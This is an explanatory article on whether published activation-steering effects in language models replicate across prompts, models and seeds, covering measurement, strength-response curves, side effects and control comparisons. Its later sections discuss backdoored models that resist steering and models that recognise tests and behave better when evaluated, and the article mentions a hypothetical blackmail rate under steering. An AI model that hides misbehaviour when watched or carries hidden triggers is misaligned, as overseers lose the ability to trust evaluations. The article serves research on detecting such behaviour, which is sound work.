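# How well published steering effects replicate across prompts, models and seeds

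## What steering is and what it means to replicate a steering result

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its prompt or trained weights. A researcher picks a property, such as honesty or a readiness to refuse requests, computes a direction in the space of those numbers that is associated with the property, and shifts the numbers along that direction as the model writes. The technique spread in 2023, and researchers have since published steering effects for sentiment, truthfulness, flattery, refusal and many other traits. Most of the first results came from one or two models, and several used fifty prompts or fewer. Even if the original demonstration worked, the effect may not hold across other prompts, other models and repeated runs.

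### Inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer computes something from the vectors of that token and those before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its values at a given layer and token are among the model's activations, the numbers the model computes afresh for every input. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, each vector in the stream holds 1,600 numbers.

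Steering rests on the idea that many human concepts correspond to directions in this space, so adding more of a direction gives more of the concept. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, doubt that this holds for every concept. They suspect that some steering failures involve concepts represented in a more complicated way than as a single direction.

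### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) introduced the method that much of the later replication work examines. The method starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. For example, one question about corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or change the model) is whether the model would agree to speak in more slang. Answer A is to consent and answer B is to refuse. Each question is turned into two prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end.

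The researchers run the model on both prompts and record the activations at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. They subtract the activations for the negative answer from those for the positive answer, and average the differences over all the questions. With $a_L(p, c)$ for the activations at layer $L$ on question $p$ with answer $c$, and $N$ questions in all, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_L(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

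To steer, they multiply $v$ by a steering strength $\alpha$ and add it to the activations $h$ at that layer while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive strength should produce more of the behaviour and a negative strength less. Subtraction removes what the two prompts share, such as topic and wording, and averaging reduces the effect of anything specific to one question. Researchers also shuffle the answer letters, because if A always marked the behaviour, the vector would also push the model towards the letter A.

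Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and three questions gave these activations:

| Question | Positive answer | Negative answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |

The average difference is (2, 0). The second number is 0 because its rise for one question cancels its fall for another. Suppose a new prompt has activations (0.5, 3). Steering at strength 1 changes them to (2.5, 3), and steering at strength 2 changes them to (4.5, 3). Suppose also that the rest of the model picks the positive answer whenever the first number exceeds the second. The model then picks the negative answer without steering and at strength 1, and the positive answer at strength 2. For a prompt with activations (0.5, 6), it would still pick the negative answer at strength 2, although steering added the same amount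 to the activations.

Even in this simple case, success on one prompt is weak evidence about the next. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of the method. The added vector is the same however much of the behaviour the model already shows, so its strength alone does not determine the result. Unlike the toy example, real models also have nonlinear later layers, and on some inputs adding the vector moves the answer in the wrong direction.

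Papers that use the same name for their steering method do not always apply it in the same way. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, follow their protocol but describe adding the vector at the last token position. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds it at every token position. Panickssery and colleagues also rescale the vectors for different behaviours to a common size before applying a strength, so a strength of 1 in their tables may not match a strength of 1 in another paper. Anyone repeating a result has to work out these details first, often by reading the code.

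### Feature steering

Feature steering takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder rather than from contrasting prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. The rebuilt activations are a constant plus the sum of $f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. Training penalises both poor rebuilding and large feature values, so fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The rebuilt activations were approximate, accounting for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it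 most. To steer, they clamp the feature, which means holding $f_i$ at a chosen value whatever the prompt, often at several times the highest value observed. In effect, this moves the activations along $d_i$ by the difference between the chosen value and the natural one, so the size of the push varies from prompt to prompt.

### How researchers showed the early effects

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses steering vectors that each come from only one pair of prompts. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the scaled difference near the start of a new prompt. The model then gave an affectionate ending to a sentence that began with hatred. Much of the paper's appeal comes from such completions, and Turner and colleagues are unusually frank about how they chose them.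 They tried contrast pairs until they found ones that worked. For each demonstration, they generated three completions on one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) and printed the most compelling. They left out one of twelve vectors because its completions were unimpressive. Afterwards they checked that the qualitative results carried over to two more seeds. They also printed some failures, including a "Love" vector that did nothing without "Hate" subtracted from it.

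The current version of that paper, which includes models from 2024, also reports quantitative tests. On 1,000 prompts from a benchmark of toxic continuations, resampled five times to obtain p-values, steering lowered average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT 6.7B and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3 8B. These effects are modest, and the paper gives no statistical test for its more striking ones.

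*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) steered the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational model, toward honesty. The main measure was accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding a fixed honesty direction raised accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% in the smaller model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the larger. A variant that computes a fresh contrast for every prompt reached 47.9% and 54.0%. Each result is a single figure with no measure of spread.

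The same paper reports a spread over 15 trials for a related task, reading truthfulness from the activations without changing them. With one source of example texts, redrawn at random for each trial, the standard deviation in the 7B model was 4.0 percentage points. That figure does not transfer to steering, but it is larger than the 3.1-point gain from the fixed direction in the same model, so the missing error bar matters. This is much less of a concern for the per-prompt variant, which gained 17 and 18 points.

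Panickssery and colleagues worked with the same two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They covered seven behaviours, built each vector from 290 to 1,000 question pairs, and tested it on 50 further questions. For corrigibility in the 13B model, the average probability of the matching answer was 0.45 at strength −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at strength 1. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the corresponding probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. Adding the sycophancy vector thus lowered the score slightly in the 13B model, and it also lowered it in the 7B model, from 0.69 to 0.62. They write, however, that steering was consistent on multiple-choice questions for every behaviour. The vector did increase sycophancy in the 7B model's free-form answers, from 0.58 to 1.26 as graded by GPT-4 on a scale up to 10.

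Those tables have no error bars. An average of 50 probabilities can have a standard error of up to about 0.07, so the drop in sycophancy could be due to chance, but the jump in corrigibility is unlikely to be. Panickssery and colleagues also compared layers on the same 50 questions that they used to report the effect. This tends to inflate the reported effect, though probably not by much here, since they chose one layer for all seven behaviours.

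The most famous steering demonstration has the least quantitative evidence. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The evidence for this and for most of their other features is a steered output printed beside an unsteered one. They note that one effect, in which the model rewrote faulty code, was sensitive to the details of the prompt. In May 2024 Anthropic put the bridge model online for 24 hours, and the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that replies to "most queries" mentioned the bridge. A count of the queries on which the effect failed would have helped much more than a significance test, because the effect is so obvious.

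In November 2024, Braun and colleagues criticized steering evaluations for relying heavily on "subjective demonstrations" and said that new methods were usually tested on their own datasets. The first criticism applies more to the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration and the gallery of completions than to contrastive activation addition, which reported quantitative results from the start. Those results lacked any measure of uncertainty, which Tan and colleagues warn may have led to over-optimistic claims.

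### Reproduction, replication and extension

Reproduction means rerunning the same experiment. Somebody who runs the public code for the corrigibility result on Llama 2 13B Chat, with the same 290 pairs and 50 questions, should get 0.83 again at strength 1, give or take small numerical differences. This catches bugs, unreported settings and copying errors, but not a lucky choice of questions. If the 50 questions happened to be easy to steer, a perfect reproduction would give the same inflated score.

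Replicating a result means testing the same claim on new data, a new model or a new run. Tan and colleagues did this for contrastive activation addition with 40 datasets and a second model, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Corrigibility was among the more steerable behaviours, though the effect varied a lot between questions. Steering hardly changed many other behaviours, and on several datasets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved the model in the opposite direction to the one intended. The narrow claim about corrigibility was therefore better supported than the broad claim that the method steers behaviours consistently, a difference that rerunning the original code could not have shown.

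Extension means testing an effect in conditions that the original claim did not cover, such as a larger model, another language or a long conversation. *Scaling laws for activation steering*, for example, tests refusal steering on models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A failed extension shows a limit on where the effect occurs, but does not refute the original finding.

Whether a test is a replication or an extension depends on how broad the original claim was. If the claim is that a recipe raises corrigibility in Llama 2 Chat, a trial in Qwen is an extension, and a failure there doesn't count against the claim. If the claim is that the recipe works in chat models generally, the Qwen trial is a replication, and a failure is evidence against the claim. Authors often test a narrow claim but write up a broad one. For example, Panickssery and colleagues name Llama 2 in their title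 but conclude that their method is broadly applicable to models trained with human feedback.

### One deployed model, or models in general

Claude 3 Sonnet was in production when Templeton and colleagues steered it. A claim about steering a particular production model is best tested on a large sample of real user prompts, each run several times on the exact weights the developer serves. Results from other models are irrelevant to such a claim. If 940 of 1,000 randomly chosen queries had drawn a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, the claim about Golden Gate Claude would be close to settled, even if the same method failed in Llama. An updated version of the model would need a fresh test because its weights differ. Outsiders can seldom run such tests. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, is proprietary, and the public demonstration lasted a day.

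The sample size for a claim about language models in general is the number of models tested. Testing ten thousand prompts on Claude 3 Sonnet gives a more precise estimate for that model but doesn't show how much the effect varies between models. Llama 2 7B and 13B share a developer and a family design, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated models would. Adding the 70B version extends the range of sizes but little else. Adding Qwen is more informative because it differs from Llama 2 in architecture and training data as well as size.

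The distinction matters in practice because developers now steer models while assessing them before release, for instance to suppress internal signs that a model has recognised a test. Panickssery and colleagues proposed steering as a tool for safety testing in 2023. They reasoned that if a small change to a model's activations can easily trigger a dangerous behaviour, the behaviour may also occur in deployment, and that if no such change can trigger it, that could be a stronger guarantee of safety. The second inference depends on the vector working, because a vector that has no effect on the assessor's prompts gives the same result as a safe model. A published success in Llama 2 gives a developer reason to try the method, but the developer still has to show that the vector changes the target behaviour in the model being released and on the prompts used in the assessment.

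## Stating the claim: outcome, strength and side effects

The claim "This vector makes the model more honest" is almost impossible to refute. If the vector raises a multiple-choice score but doesn't change the model's ordinary answers, a defender can cite the score. If it fails at one strength, a defender can say that another might have worked. A testable claim specifies the model, the kind of prompt, the outcome, the strength, the comparison and the smallest effect that would count as success. It also limits what else may change, because an effect is of little use if it ruins the text. Where a published claim leaves one of these open, anyone repeating the work should settle it before running the experiment, because otherwise some version of the claim will nearly always hold.

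### What to measure

The cheapest outcome to compute is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a question with one answer $y_+$ that shows the behaviour and one answer $y_-$ that shows its opposite, the logit difference is

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

Tan and colleagues preferred the logit difference, $m$, to the probability of the positive answer because it should respond more linearly to a change in activations. The choice affects how big an effect looks. If only the two answers are counted, increasing $m$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the positive answer from 0.50 to 0.73, but increasing it from 3 to 4 raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98. A rise in $m$ from −5 to −2 is large in logits, yet the model is still more likely to give the negative answer. The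 logit difference also covers only two prewritten answers, and the model might never produce either in conversation.

Counting how often a behaviour appears in free text is closer to what a user would see. But a count ignores the behaviour's degree, and it can miss an effect when the behaviour is already very common or very rare. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, did not test vectors that increase refusal, partly because their models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. A null result would have shown only that refusal was already near its maximum.

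A judge model, a language model that grades each answer against a written rubric, can measure how strongly an answer shows a behaviour. Its grades may also depend on length or tone, and agreement between two judges doesn't rule that out. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between judges from two model families, yet blind human ratings reproduced the main judge's ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for its judges, since the combined scores of three of them correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 answers.

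Gao and colleagues used these judges to retest three of the public vectors that Panickssery and colleagues built for Llama 2 Chat. Hallucination here means stating made-up facts.

| Vector | Model | Change in multiple choice | Change in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
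| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |

The multiple-choice figures are changes in the log-likelihood margin between the two answers, and the free-text figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 10. The free-text tests also used higher strengths, so only the signs are comparable between columns. In free text, the 95% interval excludes zero only for hallucination in the 13B model and sycophancy in the 7B model. Multiple choice alone would suggest that the refusal vector works and the sycophancy vector doesn't, but both conclusions look wrong on free text. The refusal result is less certain, because the free-text prompts may have left little room for refusal to rise.

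### The strength-response curve

A strength-response curve plots the average outcome against steering strength. Tan and colleagues measured the average logit difference $\bar m$ at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line by least squares. They called its slope the steerability:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)\,\bar m(\alpha_k)}{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

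On their grid the mean strength $\bar\alpha$ is 0 and the denominator is 7. Here are two invented vectors, P and Q, with P tested on two questions:

| Strength | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, question 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| P, question 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| P, average | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Q, average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

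For Q the numerator is 1 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5, so the steerability is 0.5. The average for P gives the same numerator and steerability. Both vectors also raise the logit difference by 0.5 over no steering at strength 1. But Q has no effect at strength 0.5 and does not suppress the behaviour at any strength in the table. On average P can both increase and suppress the behaviour, but on question 2 its effect is reversed, with a slope of −1.

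A replication could therefore match a published slope even if the effect was different. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates the slope from the change in logit difference on each input and from the fraction of inputs that are anti-steerable. At strength 1, P has an average change of 0.5, and one of its two questions is anti-steerable. Publishing the points of the curve, per question if possible, requires no extra measurements because they are already needed to calculate the slope.

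### Does the vector push a meaning or a letter?

Lettered answers can also bias steering results. Tan and colleagues found that models were easier to steer when the positive answer had a particular letter, which was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset about self-awareness. They had already balanced the letters when they extracted their vectors, so more balancing of the data cannot remove this bias.

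Gao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector follows the meaning of an answer or the letter that stands for it. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They extracted one vector for each of the three pairs of labels, using prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept these vectors fixed and changed only how the model had to answer. The tests covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,500 pairs of contexts, at a fixed layer and strength.

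The controls were five random vectors of the same length as each real one. The effect size is the change in the model's preference for the target label minus the change that a random vector caused, averaged over test pairs and divided by the standard deviation across pairs. The results below are averages over models and label pairs.

| How the model answers | Mean standardised effect | Range over the five random vectors |
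|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 | 4.84 to 5.06 |
| Letters reversed (A expected, C taboo) | −0.00 | −0.17 to 0.18 |
| The label words themselves | 5.49 | 5.23 to 5.70 |
| Invented codewords for the labels | 4.71 | 4.46 to 4.87 |

A vector that affected only the preference for the target meaning should have scored about 5 in every row. With the letters reversed, the vectors still had a strong effect, but it favoured the old letters. On the unstandardised scale, the preference for the old target letter rose by 3.19, compared with 4.63 originally, while the preference for the target meaning rose by 0.02. An effect on letters alone can produce the score of zero. Suppose each vector raised its target letter by half a unit and lowered its starting letter by half a unit. With the original letters, every vector would score 1. With A and C exchanged, the vector from taboo to expected would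 score −1 and the other two would score 0.5 each, which averages to zero.

In the last two rows of the table, the prompts offered no A, B or C, and the vectors still favoured the right label, so they carried some information about the meaning as well as the letter. When letter and meaning conflicted, Llama, Mistral and Gemma mostly followed the letter, and Qwen mostly followed the meaning. In a further test with 108 combinations of labels, symbols and row orders, the effect depended more on the symbol's place in its alphabet (C, Z or 3) than on its row on the page.

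This damages published results less than the zero suggests, at least for vectors built from shuffled letters. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B for the public hallucination and refusal vectors, the effect was 94% to 110% of its original size. Shuffling would also have changed the NormBank result. Averaging vectors from all six letter assignments cut the effect with the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26 and raised the effect with label words from 2.85 to 3.91, so a large part of the original gain came from the fixed letters.

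The problem also varies by task. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, the vectors followed the meaning under all five reassignments of the letters. But those vectors mostly came from middle layers, and on NormBank the preference for letters appeared only in later layers, so the difference may be due to the layer rather than the task. A claim that a vector steers meaning should still hold when the letters are reassigned, and checking this takes little extra work because the same frozen vector can be reused.

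### What a model reports and what it does

Questionnaires are an attractive outcome measure because they take much less work to run than behavioural tests. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single vector changes both questionnaire answers and behaviour. They built vectors in nine ways for four open models and tested each on two questionnaires and two gambling tasks. In one task the model chooses how many cards to turn over at the risk of hitting a loss, and in the other how far to pump a balloon that may burst. They counted an effect only if it went in the intended direction and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of eight random vectors.

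Five of the nine methods used descriptions of a person, such as someone who seeks thrills. The vectors from these methods passed the test in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in 0 of 40 on the gambling tasks. The models described themselves as risk-takers, but their gambling did not change.

Two other methods used the contrast between situations in which the model had itself chosen more or less risk, without any descriptions. These vectors passed in all 16 behavioural combinations, with a median effect of 42 control standard deviations, but hardly changed the questionnaire results. Only 7% of their effect carried over to the other gambling task, so they seem to encode something closer to "turn over more cards" than to risk-taking.

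The remaining two methods used direct instructions to take or avoid risk, and changed both outcomes. One of the instructions, "Flip as many cards as possible", mentions quantity as well as risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions linked to wording, quantities and answer format from these vectors, 32% of the behavioural effect remained (95% interval 18% to 47%). The same treatment left 74% of the effect of vectors built from the model's own choices. They also combined a vector that moves self-report with one that moves behaviour, using opposite signs. Reported and actual risk then moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

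The study covers one trait in mid-sized models and measures behaviour by the probabilities of single decisions rather than by long tasks. These limits do not easily explain the result of 0 of 40. "Makes the model more risk-seeking" is at least two claims, one about questionnaire answers and one about behaviour, and evidence from a questionnaire supports only the first.

### Weaker, or in need of a higher strength?

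When researchers test a steering vector in a new setting, they often report its effect there divided by its effect in the original setting. A ratio of 0.5 could mean that the vector's maximum effect has halved, or that it can still reach the same maximum but needs a higher strength. Pharmacologists make this distinction between a drug's efficacy, which is its maximum effect, and its potency, which is how small a dose it needs.

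Suppose the effect follows

$$E(\alpha) = E_{\max}\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + c}$$

where $E_{\max}$ is the largest possible effect and $c$ is the strength that gives half of it. In the original setting, let $E_{\max}$ be 80 percentage points and $c$ be 4, so strength 4 gives 40 points. In the new setting, strength 4 gives 20. Halving $E_{\max}$ to 40 would explain this, and so would raising $c$ from 4 to 12. At strength 36 the original effect is 72 points, and the two explanations now predict 36 and 60. A second strength tells them apart, whereas no amount of extra data at strength 4 can.

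In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured strength-response curves for vectors that induce or bypass refusal, both in ordinary chat and with the same models working as agents, which use tools over several turns. On all five curve pairs in the main audit, the ratio of the agent response to the chat response was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For the vector that induces refusal in Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 10.05 to 0.84. A label such as "this model amplifies steering when it acts as an agent" would therefore have depended on the strength tested.

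Comparing the midpoints of the curves was more informative. Gemma 3 12B reached half the maximum effect as an agent at 62% of the strength it needed in chat. Llama 3.1 8B needed a higher strength as an agent than in chat (5.9 against 4.8). This is the only clear upward shift, and its interval includes zero when Pinto leaves out the highest strengths, so there is little evidence that models differ in the sign of the shift. The case against the single ratio doesn't depend on the Llama result, because the ratio still crosses 1 on the other four pairs.

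A success rate also doesn't show the size of the shift. If steering raises a score by 0.02 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 0.05 on 30, it succeeds 70% of the time, but the average change is slightly negative. Pinto cites a case from Agarwal (2026) in which one method had a 71.0% win rate and a mean change of −0.004. The mean used one fixed strength, but the win rate used the best positive strength for each pair, and picking the best of several noisy results inflates it. A claim should include both the success rate and the mean change, measured at the same strength, chosen beforehand.

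### Side effects are part of the outcome

Strong steering can make a model's outputs incoherent, and a fitted curve may not show it. In one of Pinto's tests, on OLMo 2 7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at strength 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The curve fitted to these points put the agent's midpoint 20 units above the midpoint in chat, which would have been the largest upward shift in the study. Measured by where the observed curve crossed the halfway level, the shift was 3.6 units downwards. Pinto excluded the result. Someone who looked only at the fitted midpoints would have reported a large upward shift, so studies should report the share of coherent outputs beside the main outcome at every strength.

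Steering can change many behaviours besides the target even when the text stays readable. Ong and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B towards dozens of behaviours, one at a time, and had a judge score every answer on all 67 behaviours in their list. They found the range of strengths that left the text intact, chose five strengths within it, generated four answers per prompt at each, and fitted a slope for each of up to 96 prompts. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours were linked, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

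Most of these links probably did not come from the judge giving similar scores to similar-sounding behaviours. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the steered effects, while the strongest pattern in the same judge's scores of unsteered text explained at most 10%. A vector that appears to make a model more thorough or more helpful may be shifting its answers along this trade-off.

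Side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Comparing the angle between two vectors, the common check, cannot detect this because the angle is the same in both directions. Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects a later one, and how each behaviour shows up there. Among the 10% of side effects they predicted to be largest, they got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Their method was worse at finding the largest effects than knowing which behaviours tend to change. It can help researchers decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

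Siu and colleagues turned the same concern into a benchmark, known in an earlier version as *SteeringControl*. They applied five steering methods to three models, aiming to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and scored each steered model on 18 datasets. For a dataset $d$ with score $y_d$ before steering and $y'_d$ after it, they define

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d} \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

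where $T$ is the set of target datasets and $O$ the set of all others. Raising a target score from 0.60 to 0.80 gives an effectiveness of 0.5, since it closes half the gap to a perfect score. If four other scores change by 0.10, −0.10, 0 and 0, the entanglement is about 0.07, although the plain average change is zero.

Reasoning scores hardly moved, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours such as sycophancy moved most, along with moral and political judgments. Many papers offer an unchanged reasoning benchmark as proof of no side effects, but this is weak evidence because reasoning is the least likely to change. Some side effects also changed sign between models. Steering against hallucination moved the political answers of Gemma 2 2B to the left and those of Llama 3.1 8B to the right.

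Side effects also depend on steering strength. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. A paper that used such a filter may therefore report a smaller effect than one that didn't, even if the vectors are equally good.

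### A vague claim, rewritten

The example below restates the claim "this vector makes the model less sycophantic" in terms of what the model does when a user objects to a correct answer, so testing it requires neither a questionnaire nor answer letters. Each response can be scored against an answer key, without a judge. A vector could pass this test by making the model stubborn, so the claim also covers cases where the user's objection is correct. The numbers are examples, and a real claim would need reasons for them.

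> The test uses 500 factual questions, drawn at random from a named public set, that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers correctly without steering. None of them was used to build the vector or choose its settings. After the model answers, a scripted user objects. When the sycophancy vector is added at layer 14, at strength −1, to every token from the objection onwards, the model abandons its correct answer at least 10 percentage points less often than without steering, and at least 5 points less often than with any of ten random vectors of the same length. This rate falls at each step from strength 0 to −0.5 to −1. On 500 further questions that the model first answered wrongly, it accepts a correct objection at most 3 points less often than without steering. At strength −1, at least 99% of its replies are coherent, and their average length changes by less than 10%. The claim fails if the results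 don't meet all of these conditions.

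## Choosing what to compare the effect with

The sycophancy claim above compares the steered model with the same model without steering and with the same model steered along random vectors. These comparisons rule out different explanations. If a steered model resorts to blackmail in 40 of 100 runs, that figure alone doesn't show whether the vector's direction mattered. The unsteered model might do so in 38 runs, or a random vector of the same size might also produce 40.

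| Comparison | Explanation it rules out if the intended vector clearly does more |
|---|---|
| No steering | The model behaves this way anyway |
| Random direction of equal size | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Vector from an unrelated contrast | Any difference between two similar sentences has the effect |
| The same vector reversed | The push merely disrupts the model, whichever way it points |
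| Plain prompt asking for the behaviour | An instruction would have worked as well |

The unsteered run should use the same prompts, sampling settings and number of runs as the steered one. It also helps to run the steering code once with the strength set to 0. If the results differ from the ordinary model's, the code has a bug.

Comparing a steered model only with the unsteered model can mislead. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports attempts to suppress deception with several vectors and with six random directions. The unsteered model scored 6.2 on fabrication. At strength −1.5, one vector lowered the score by 40%, to 3.7, but the random directions gave scores from 3.1 to 11.8. At strength −1, the same vector lowered the score to 1.3, while the random directions gave 4.1 to 10.5. The result at −1 is therefore better evidence, because at −1.5 random directions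 also had large effects.

### Random directions are an easy test

To make a random direction, researchers usually draw each number independently from a normal distribution and rescale the result to the length of the steering vector. For a small push, the outcome $m$ changes roughly in proportion to the overlap between the vector and the gradient $g$, which is the direction in which the outcome rises fastest:

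$$m(h + \alpha v) \approx m(h) + \alpha\, g \cdot v$$

In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random vector typically has about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the greatest possible overlap with the gradient. For the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL, that is one fortieth, so a small random push should do very little. But a vector extracted from two sentences lies among the directions in which the model's activations vary from text to text, and it may overlap more with the gradient whatever the sentences were about.

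Outperforming random directions shows that a steering vector isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the vector works through the concept it is named after. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths.

Some vectors fail even this easy comparison with random directions. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried in *Ghost Hunt* to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Anthropic had earlier shown that simple probes, which are directions used to read a property from a model's activations, can detect such models. Harabor and colleagues built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it worked no better than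 steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

A direction built from the trigger did better, though a user who suspects a backdoor would not know the trigger. The failure shows that a direction can be good for detecting a state and useless for changing it, not that steering can't work on backdoors. Without the random directions for comparison, any fall in the backdoor rate could have been credited to the probe. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A vector that suppresses a backdoor by ruining the model's prose should not count as better than a control that leaves both intact.

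### Steering against evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, which would make the test falsely reassuring. Developers have therefore tried to suppress this recognition with steering, then checked whether the model behaved worse.

The case for this approach rests largely on an experiment in which the researchers knew the right answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluation but not during deployment. They began with further pretraining on documents that described this behaviour. Steering then made the model act as if it were deployed, even during evaluation. They had computed the steering vector from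 the model as it was before this training, so they could not have fitted it to the type hints.

This is good evidence that such a vector can work as intended. However, any intervention that disrupts a trained habit could in principle reduce type hints, so controls matter here too. A harmless habit that researchers train into a model also differs from whatever a production model has learned about tests.

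Anthropic has applied the method to its own models before release. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, recounts, its researchers steered along sparse autoencoder features and contrasts such as fictional against real scenarios, and the model mentioned being tested less often. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied the model's release, describes the next round in more detail. Anthropic used four contrasts:

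| Vector | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Evaluation Awareness | System prompts indicating evaluation against others indicating none, taken from Hua and colleagues |
| Evaluation Awareness (HA) | The same system prompts followed by a generic user message, with activations from the last token |
| Testing vs. Conversation | An AI being tested in a simulated conversation against an AI having a conversation |
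| Fiction vs. Real | A fictional scenario against a real one |

The researchers took each vector from every layer and subtracted it at every layer. They scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average size of the activations at the middle layer, and used a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest they could use before the model's outputs became odd. Because a single factor scaled all the layers, two vectors matched in size at the middle layer could still differ at other layers, which makes equal size harder to guarantee than when steering one layer.

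The comparison also included several vectors labelled "random". These came from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it, so they were a harder test than truly random directions.

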